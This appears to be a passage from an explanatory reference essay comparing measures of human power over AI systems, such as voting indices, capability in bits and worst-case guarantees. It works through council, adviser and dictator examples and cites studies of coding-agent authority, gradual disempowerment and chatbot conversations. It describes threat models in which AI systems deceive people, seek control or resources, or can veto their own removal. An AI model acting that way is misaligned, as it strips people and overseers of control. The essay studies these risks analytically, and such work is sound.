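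Heitzig and Potham also expect effects they haven't modelled formally. The system might deceive people about how others will behave if false expectations helped them reach more goals. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether that would be a problem if people's power were growing too.

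Heitzig and Potham's measure can't compare human power with AI power directly, because it doesn't score the AI's power. It is an absolute measure, but also a relational one, because a person's capabilities depend on what others, including the AI, will do. Oberman assumes the worst about the AI, while Heitzig and Potham use its expected behaviour. If a robot will fetch any of eight meals on request, and its owner could get only one of them without it, the owner has 3 bits of power over dinner by Heitzig and Potham's measure. A guarantee like Oberman's counts only the one meal the owner could get without the robot.

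### Which participants can get something done

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) apply a measure to coding agents that people already use, which are programs that write and run code on a user's computer. They listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as reading a file of passwords or deleting a file outside the project folder. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest sets of participants that could bring it about. The participants are the user, the AI assistant and sometimes a second AI that reviews the assistant's requests.

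These sets are the minimal winning coalitions of voting theory, except that the researchers had to work out the decision rule from the software. A participant's score is:

authority = the sum, over all outcomes, of 1/d, divided by 599

where d is the size of the smallest such coalition that includes the participant. An outcome that the participant can bring about alone counts as 1, one that takes two participants counts as a half, and one in which the participant has no necessary role counts as 0.

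In OpenAI's agent Codex, when the user has to approve risky requests, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. The other two are impossible. Each score counts half of the 279 shared outcomes, so the assistant's is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764, and the user's is (279/2)/599, or 0.233.

| Codex setting | Assistant | User | AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
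| User approves risky requests | 0.764 | 0.233 | none |
| A second AI approves them | 0.764 | none | 0.457 |
| Full access, no approval | 1.000 | none | none |

Full access adds only two outcomes to those the system could already achieve, but it lets the assistant achieve all of them alone. Replacing the user with an AI reviewer doesn't change the assistant's score, so someone who looked only at that score would not notice that the user had been replaced.

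Chen and colleagues considered dividing a fixed total among participants, as the Shapley-Shubik and Deegan-Packel indices do, but decided against it because one participant can gain authority without another losing any. For example, a Codex assistant can start helper agents with the same permissions, and each of them also scores 0.764. A share measure would lower the original assistant's score with every new helper, even though it could still do everything it could before.

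The measure is therefore absolute, but it is also relational, since a new approval requirement lowers the assistant's score. The earlier example of a company where shareholder A needs either B or C to pass a proposal shows what the measure detects and what it misses. The second rule in the table is Chen and colleagues' own example, in which either A alone or B and C together can act.

| Scores of A, B and C | A needs B or C | A alone, or B with C |
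| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Banzhaf measure | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Authority | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The older measures give the same numbers for both rules. The authority score reflects that A can act alone under the second rule, but under the company's rule it gives all three members the same score, although only A can block every proposal. This matters for human oversight because a person's power over an AI system often consists of being able to stop it. For example, if an action needs the user's approval and either of two AI agents could carry it out, the user and both agents each score one half, though only the user is indispensable.

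The scores also describe what participants could do, not what they usually do. Chen and colleagues point out that people approve most of the requests they see, so a user with a score of 0.233 may rarely affect the result. The scores count every outcome equally, however harmful it is. The user's score covers only what happens through the agent, not what the user can do on the computer without it.

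### Shares of an economy

Unlike a coding agent, a society doesn't have a handful of participants and a list of permissions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over society without any AI system trying to take it. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Governments funded by oil revenue, for example, tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments that have to tax them. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

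They propose tracking this with indicators for each part of society, though they give no values for them:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI; the amount AI systems spend unsupervised |
| Culture | the proportion of widely consumed content that people create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are |
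| Politics | how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them; the role of AI in courts, policy and security; how well democratic procedures still affect outcomes |

Many of these are share measures, which don't show whether people can meet their basic needs. They can therefore miss what Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet those needs. The paper distinguishes this from *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep or increase their wealth but command a shrinking part of the economy.

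Suppose people's income rises from 100 to 150, while the income that AI systems control rises from nothing to 1,350. People's share of income falls from 100 to 10 per cent, though they can buy more than before. Then AI-run companies bid up the price of land, energy and food until everything people need costs three times as much. People's 150 now buys what 50 used to, but their share of income is still 10 per cent, because a share measures only their loss relative to AI systems, not their absolute loss.

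AI's share of GDP also measures what produces income, not who controls it. If people owned the AI systems and decided how to spend the proceeds, the share could be high while people remained in charge. The indicators for company decisions and unsupervised spending measure control more directly, but someone has to judge whether an AI system really made a decision that a manager signed. A related question, which Kulveit and colleagues list as unsolved, is how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

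### What happens in conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers regard people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's true values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment. A conversation scored highly if, for instance, the chatbot confirmed a delusion, or the user repeatedly asked it for moral judgements or asked it to script their side of a relationship.

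A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe. In tests, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. The small model kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations, so the results probably miss some cases.

| | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
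| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | below 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Signs that harm had occurred included users sending messages the chatbot had written and later saying that the words weren't theirs. Such cases could be detected only if users came back and said so in the same conversation, so the true rate is probably higher.

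These are rates of events, not measures of how much power anyone has. The definition behind them is also neither relational nor a share, because whether someone's beliefs are true, or their actions fit their values, doesn't depend on what other agents could do. Sharma and colleagues say they are concerned with outcomes, not capacities, and that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. By that standard, Oberman's driver is not disempowered as long as the directions are good and the driver still goes where they want to go.

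Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that judged its chatbot by user approval could mistake a rise in disempowerment for an improvement.

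## Which measure registers which loss of human power?

Bales divides human disempowerment into three forms, and people can suffer one without the others. *Disenfranchisement* happens when humanity as a species loses the influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. *Incapacitation* happens when people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, which requires food, shelter, other people and something worth doing. *Domination* happens when someone holds illegitimate power over people.

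In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Everyone still has the means to a good life, but people have no say in most of what civilisation does. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement. He is less sure that it should be called disempowerment, because he thinks that depends partly on whether it would be bad.

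Domination is the only form of power in which one party's gain is by definition another's loss. For the other two forms, an AI system's gain in power implies a human loss only given a further premise about how the system acquires or uses that power. Bales considers two routes to that loss. The first is that AI systems seek control over people, to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This route works only for systems of middling ability, because a weak system couldn't take control and a very strong one would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human resistance. It also requires force to work better than trade, and countries that want one another's goods often do better by trading than by going to war.

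The second route is that AI systems take resources that people need. This requires neither condition, since a system could take people's land or energy even if its goals had nothing to do with what they did. Bales thinks that on either route, large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement is much more likely if some systems have goals that reach far into the future and could use almost unlimited resources. He regards the existing arguments for this as speculative.

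The same rise in an AI system's power could therefore accompany any of these losses or none of them, so we have to apply the measures to people to find out which. The four cases below are this reference's own calculations and use illustrative numbers. The first three cases each start with three people who decide by majority.

### Richer but outvoted

Three people manage a common fund by majority vote, and each also has a private decision with two options. They then give a seat to an AI system that has made them much richer. The AI gets three votes, each person keeps one, and a motion now needs four of the six. The AI's work also increases the options in each person's private decision from two to nine.

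The AI and any one person together have the four votes needed to pass a proposal, but the three people have only three votes and can't pass anything without the AI. A person is pivotal only when the AI votes yes and the other two people vote no, so each person's Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Of the 24 orders in which the four members could vote yes, a person is pivotal only in the 2 where they come second, right after the AI. Each person's Shapley-Shubik index therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/12, and the AI has the remaining 3/4.

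Average optimal value rises instead. If the rewards for the private options are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of two is worth 2/3 on average and the best of nine is worth 9/10. The value of the vote falls from 0.583 to 0.521, by the formula that converts a chance of being pivotal into average optimal value. If the fund and the private matter are equally important to a person, the total rises from 1.25 to 1.42. The total falls only if the fund matters more than 3.7 times as much as the private matter.

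Heitzig and Potham's measure also shows a net gain. If the others voted by coin toss, a person had a 3/4 chance before the reform of getting a motion passed, and the same chance of getting it defeated. Afterwards the chances are 1/2 for passing it and 5/8 for defeating it. Each person loses about 0.8 bits of power from this change, if we ignore delay and count only the two results of the vote as goals, but gains 2.2 bits from the seven extra private options.

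What people can guarantee depends on where the new options come from. Previously, any two of the three people could pass or block a motion, whatever the third did. Now all three must agree to block one. If the AI could also withdraw the extra options, a guarantee like Oberman's would count only the original two options.

In Bales's terms, the three people have suffered some disenfranchisement but no incapacitation. Anyone who sums this up in one number has to decide how many private options a say in the fund is worth, and readers of the number won't see that decision.

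### An adviser without a vote

One response is to keep AI systems out of the council. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of company through which AI agents could hold assets. It considers the objection that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment, and replies in part that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Suppose the AI has no seat and only advises the three people, who decide by majority. On each motion, each person follows the AI's advice with probability 1/2 and otherwise votes by coin toss. The advice settles the vote if the opposite advice would have reversed the result.

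| People who follow the advice | Probability | Chance that the advice settles the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

With one follower, the advice decides the vote only if the other two people's coins disagree. Altogether, the adviser settles 11/16 of the votes, or about 69 per cent. It has no vote, so its formal power index is zero, and each person still has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3 and a Banzhaf measure of 1/2.

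A calculation based on how people actually vote gives a different result. Each person agrees with the advice three-quarters of the time, so any two of them disagree with each other only 3/8 of the time. A person's own judgement settles the vote when they aren't following the advice and the other two disagree. This happens with probability 3/16, so the adviser is nearly four times as likely as any member to settle the vote. An index can register this if someone adds the adviser to the list of players, as Hu and Shapley's command games do for an office clerk, but the voting rule itself gives no reason to do so.

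Much less reliance is enough in a large electorate. Suppose 10,001 people vote and each has a 1 per cent chance of following the adviser. About 100 of them then vote as a bloc, while the others vote as if by coin toss, typically leaving a margin of about 100 votes. The adviser decides the outcome about 68 per cent of the time, although 99 per cent of the voters ignore it. Each voter's Banzhaf measure is 0.8 per cent. The example exaggerates the danger in real elections, where Gelman and colleagues found that opinion swings across whole regions and margins are much wider than coin-tossing implies.

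The people's guarantee also shrinks. If all three want a motion to pass and the adviser opposes it, the motion passes only if at least two of the three rely on themselves, which happens half the time. Without the adviser, a motion that all three support always passes.

Still, they may be better off taking the advice. Suppose each motion has a right answer by the people's own standards, which each person alone finds 60 per cent of the time and the adviser finds 90 per cent of the time. The majority is right 65 per cent of the time without the adviser, and 83 per cent if each person follows the adviser half the time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that AI systems with the right aims would be less selfish and more competent than people, so handing decisions to them could increase our effective control.

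But if the adviser always recommended the wrong answer, the majority would be right only 22 per cent of the time. For a single vote, the advice is worth following as long as the chance of such an adviser is below about 29 per cent. Over many votes the limit could be higher, since people might notice that the advice was bad, or lower, since a bad adviser might do damage that later votes couldn't undo.

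### One humanity or many people

In the council with the AI member, the three people hold 1/12 of the power each, or 1/4 in total. If they always voted as a bloc, the bloc and the AI would have three votes each, and neither could reach four without the other. The Shapley-Shubik index would then give each side 1/2.

If the three people form a bloc and settle their common position by majority, each person's Banzhaf measure rises from 1/8 to 1/4 and their Shapley-Shubik index from 1/12 to 1/6, even though a person must sometimes cast a vote they disagree with. The AI's Banzhaf measure falls from 7/8 to 1/2, because its advantage came mostly from needing only one ally among three people who didn't coordinate.

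How much power humanity has left therefore depends on whether people act together. Disenfranchisement concerns the species as a whole, which suggests treating humanity as a single player. Treated this way, humanity had total power over the fund before the reform and can now block motions but not pass them.

A serious drawback of the single-player reading is that it misses power that some people lose to others. If no AI joins and one of the three people becomes sole ruler, the other two lose all their influence, but the Shapley-Shubik indices still sum to 1 and humanity, taken as one player, still decides everything. Bales's definition has the same consequence, since he says that disenfranchisement would rule out even control by the whims of a single human dictator. He acknowledges elsewhere that a group of people could use AI to disempower everyone else, but he sets this aside to concentrate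 on AI takeover.

This matters because power might well end up with a few people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need, but finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose control of systems that did what they wanted. Its author guesses that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Tracking only humanity's total power would miss extreme concentration.

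Heitzig and Potham's group measure registers both kinds of loss. They require that adding an all-powerful person to a population leave the population's power unchanged, so a ruler's gain can't make up for what the subjects lose. With their inequality parameter ξ set to 1, the three people's penalties for lacking power over the fund add up to 2.67 under majority rule, 4.5 under a human ruler and 4.68 in the council with the AI. By this measure, replacing majority rule with a human ruler is nearly as bad as giving an AI a veto over everything.

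### An agent that no longer exists

Measures of power disagree about death, which should be an easy case. When a person who can choose between two private options dies, their POWER falls only from 2/3 to 1/2, the score of any destroyed agent. When a living person goes from a thousand options to two, their POWER falls from 0.999 to 0.667, about twice the loss they would then suffer by dying.

The Banzhaf measure assigns zero power to a dead member. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power over the private matter is also zero, because only one outcome is left and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Tarsney's ranking puts a destroyed agent below a survivor.

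The Shapley-Shubik index has a different problem, which is that members' indices sum to 1 however few members remain, provided they can still pass motions. If one member of a three-person council dies and a motion still needs two votes, each survivor's index rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the human total stays at 1. Each survivor's Banzhaf measure stays at 1/2, because each is now pivotal whenever the other votes yes. The death shows up only in the shorter list of members.

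Group measures of capability also need a rule for who is on that list. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, every person adds a penalty, so if the dead were removed from the list, an AI system trying to raise humanity's score could do so by letting people die. The dead must therefore stay on the list, with no power. Births cause the reverse problem, since every new person lowers the score unless they are all-powerful. Heitzig and Potham expect large-scale use of their method to raise questions like those of population ethics, along with the question of who counts as human.

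A score of zero isn't always right for the dead either. Bales calls it plausible that human extinction would end human influence, but not inevitable, because people might leave a plan for AI systems to carry out afterwards. A person's will works the same way. All the measures above concern what an agent can still choose, so they leave out choices the agent has already made and can't revise.

### The cases side by side

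The table shows how each case changes the position of the people affected. The average optimal values are calculated as if a person could ignore any advice. The changes in capability cover the vote and the private options together, except in the last column.

| Measure | AI joins the council | Adviser without a vote | One human rules (effect on the other two) | A person dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
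| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/3 to 1/12 | no change | 1/3 to 0, but the human total stays at 1 | survivors' values still sum to 1 |
| Banzhaf measure | 1/2 to 1/8 | no change | 1/2 to 0 | 1/2 to 0 |
| Average optimal value of the vote | 0.583 to 0.521 | 0.583 to 0.563 | 0.583 to 0.500 | 0.583 to 0.500 |
| Average optimal value of private options | 0.667 to 0.900 | no change | no change | 0.667 to 0.500 |
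| Capability, in bits | up 1.4 | down 0.7 | down 1.2 | 1 to 0 for private options |
| What people can guarantee by acting together | from passing or blocking to blocking only | from every vote to half of them | from passing or blocking to neither | nothing for the person who died |

The adviser doesn't change the voting power indices, and it lowers average optimal value only slightly. The person's own vote is worth a little less because the other two voters now tend to agree. If we instead assume the person keeps following the advice half the time, the value of the vote drops to 0.531.

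### Matching measures to losses

Disenfranchisement is a loss of influence over decisions, so the natural measure is the chance of being pivotal in the decisions that shape civilisation. The adviser case suggests calculating this chance from people's behaviour as well as the formal rule, and the single-ruler case suggests calculating it for each person as well as for humanity.

Even then, a measure of people's power over today's decisions doesn't show whether they could recover lost influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's path and of any realistic way to restore it. This could happen to people who are alive and prosperous. The paper doesn't count delegation as disempowerment if people can still replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

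The council shows why the rule for changing the rules needs a separate measurement. Suppose that under one constitution the three people can abolish the AI's seat by agreeing among themselves, and under another any such change needs four votes. Ordinary motions work identically under both, so every index in the table is the same. But the people could take back the fund tomorrow under the first constitution, while the AI can veto its own removal under the second. An analyst who applied the indices only to ordinary motions would miss this important difference.

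Capability measures suit incapacitation, but they need a list of the capabilities that matter. Suppose a person can choose whether to eat and has one film to watch, and a change then leaves them with no food and eight films. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, they lose one bit of power over food and gain three over films, so their power at that moment rises by two bits, though starvation would later lower their long-term score. Average optimal value with independent random rewards has a similar flaw, since it treats food as one option among many. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid a list of essential capabilities because it is difficult to compile and an AI system would need a deep grasp of human meanings to apply it. Their approach is easier to calculate, but Bales's incapacitation concerns the capabilities such a list would contain.

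Measures of what people can guarantee fit domination best, because people can be dominated without anyone ever interfering with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. The paper's example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave probably still adjusts his conduct to suit his master, so the master controls him anyway. Basteck and Lojkine also use the example of a slave with a kind master, to show that someone can be well off without any power.

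A guarantee calculated from the worst the other party could do matches the first part of Pettit's definition but overlooks impunity. Any passing driver could mount the pavement and run over a pedestrian, so a strict worst-case guarantee would leave every pedestrian with almost nothing. But drivers don't dominate pedestrians, because the law holds drivers to account. To measure domination, the calculation should cover only what the other party could do with impunity.

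Far more capable parties are harder to hold accountable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts a superintelligent AI with an independent central bank, whose mandate legislators can change and occasionally do. A formal power to overrule a superintelligence would matter little if people could not use it in practice. On this view, better institutions may not end the domination, because it comes from the gap in ability.

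Bales thinks AI systems as powerful as he assumes would probably dominate people in this potential sense, though they might set up institutions to restrain one another. He therefore concentrates on active domination, in which the systems actually direct people. A guarantee can't distinguish active from potential domination. Detecting active domination requires comparing what people do with what they would have done otherwise, as Dahl does.

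### Does a falling share matter?

People in the first case have more choice than before but a smaller share of the power, and commentators disagree about whether such a change would be a loss. In January 2025 Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost relative power during the industrial revolution, though individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse and most other people lived better. He added that AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration, and that we think it good when children grow up and pursue their own goals.

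Another commenter asked what people would have left to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could live off land, businesses and investments, as retired people do, and that the law would protect them, as it already protects each of us from everyone else, who could easily overpower us together. A critic replied that chimpanzees couldn't have set up a law to keep people out of their forests.

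The critic has the stronger argument. The law protects weak individuals partly because nearly everyone is one and needs the same protection. AI systems stronger than all people together might need property law among themselves but have no reason to extend it to humans. Barnett's argument works if the systems want to uphold the law or if people keep enough power to enforce it, and in the second case people's share of power is what protects them.

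*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the premise that people's share would fall. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among them may drive the wages down, and governments could tax what remains at more than 50%. The argument depends on AI systems not working against their owners and on governments being able to collect the tax. It also doesn't settle how most people would fare, since the author expects the income to go to a small fraction of humanity.

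People can lose power even if their share of wealth never changes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* discusses an essay which argues that, once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate. Everyone could become very rich while the ranking of fortunes never changed. Neither a person's wealth nor their share of wealth would fall, but they could no longer move up the ranking by working or starting a business. A measure of income wouldn't detect this loss, but a capability measure would if its list of goals included "become richer than my neighbour".

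The strongest case for ignoring shares comes from abundance. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider artificial minds whose claims to resources and influence might be far stronger than any human's. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they suggest a compromise in which such minds receive nearly all of society's resources and people keep a small part, which could still be very large because the minds would produce so much. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* reports their estimate that having 0.01 per cent of the resources might be 90 per cent as good for people as having all of them. The critic complains that they don't explain why, and presumes they think extra resources do little for someone already very rich.

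How plausible the estimate is depends on how quickly the benefits of resources level off. Assume that wellbeing is zero at some bare minimum of resources. If it then grows with the logarithm of resources, cutting resources to a ten-thousandth removes four factors of ten. That is a tenth of total wellbeing only if the whole is 40 factors of ten above the minimum, which is an implausibly large economy. If wellbeing instead has a ceiling, and the distance to it halves whenever resources double, someone with ten times the minimum has 90 per cent of the most wellbeing anyone could have. The whole then needs to be only about 100,000 times the minimum.

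Average optimal value has a ceiling, and nine private options already give 9/10 of the maximum, so a person with many options gains little from having more. Heitzig and Potham's measure has no ceiling. It grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling adds one bit, however many options the person already has.

International relations scholars have had a similar dispute about states. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) describes one school that assumes states care mostly about their own gains and so expects cooperation, and another that assumes they compare their gains with others' and so expects conflict. Relative gains matter when a stronger party could later use its advantage to take what the weaker one has. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* finds that worries about relative gains impede cooperation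 most between two parties, and much less when there are more. If that carries over, people should care more about their share when facing a single AI system, or several acting as one, than when facing many rival systems they could ally with.

People can lose an absolute gain if the arrangement that supplies it ends. In the first case, each person went from two private options to nine but lost most of their say over the common fund. If the fund pays for the new options and the council must renew the spending every year, the AI can end the spending by voting no, and the three people can't restore it without its vote.
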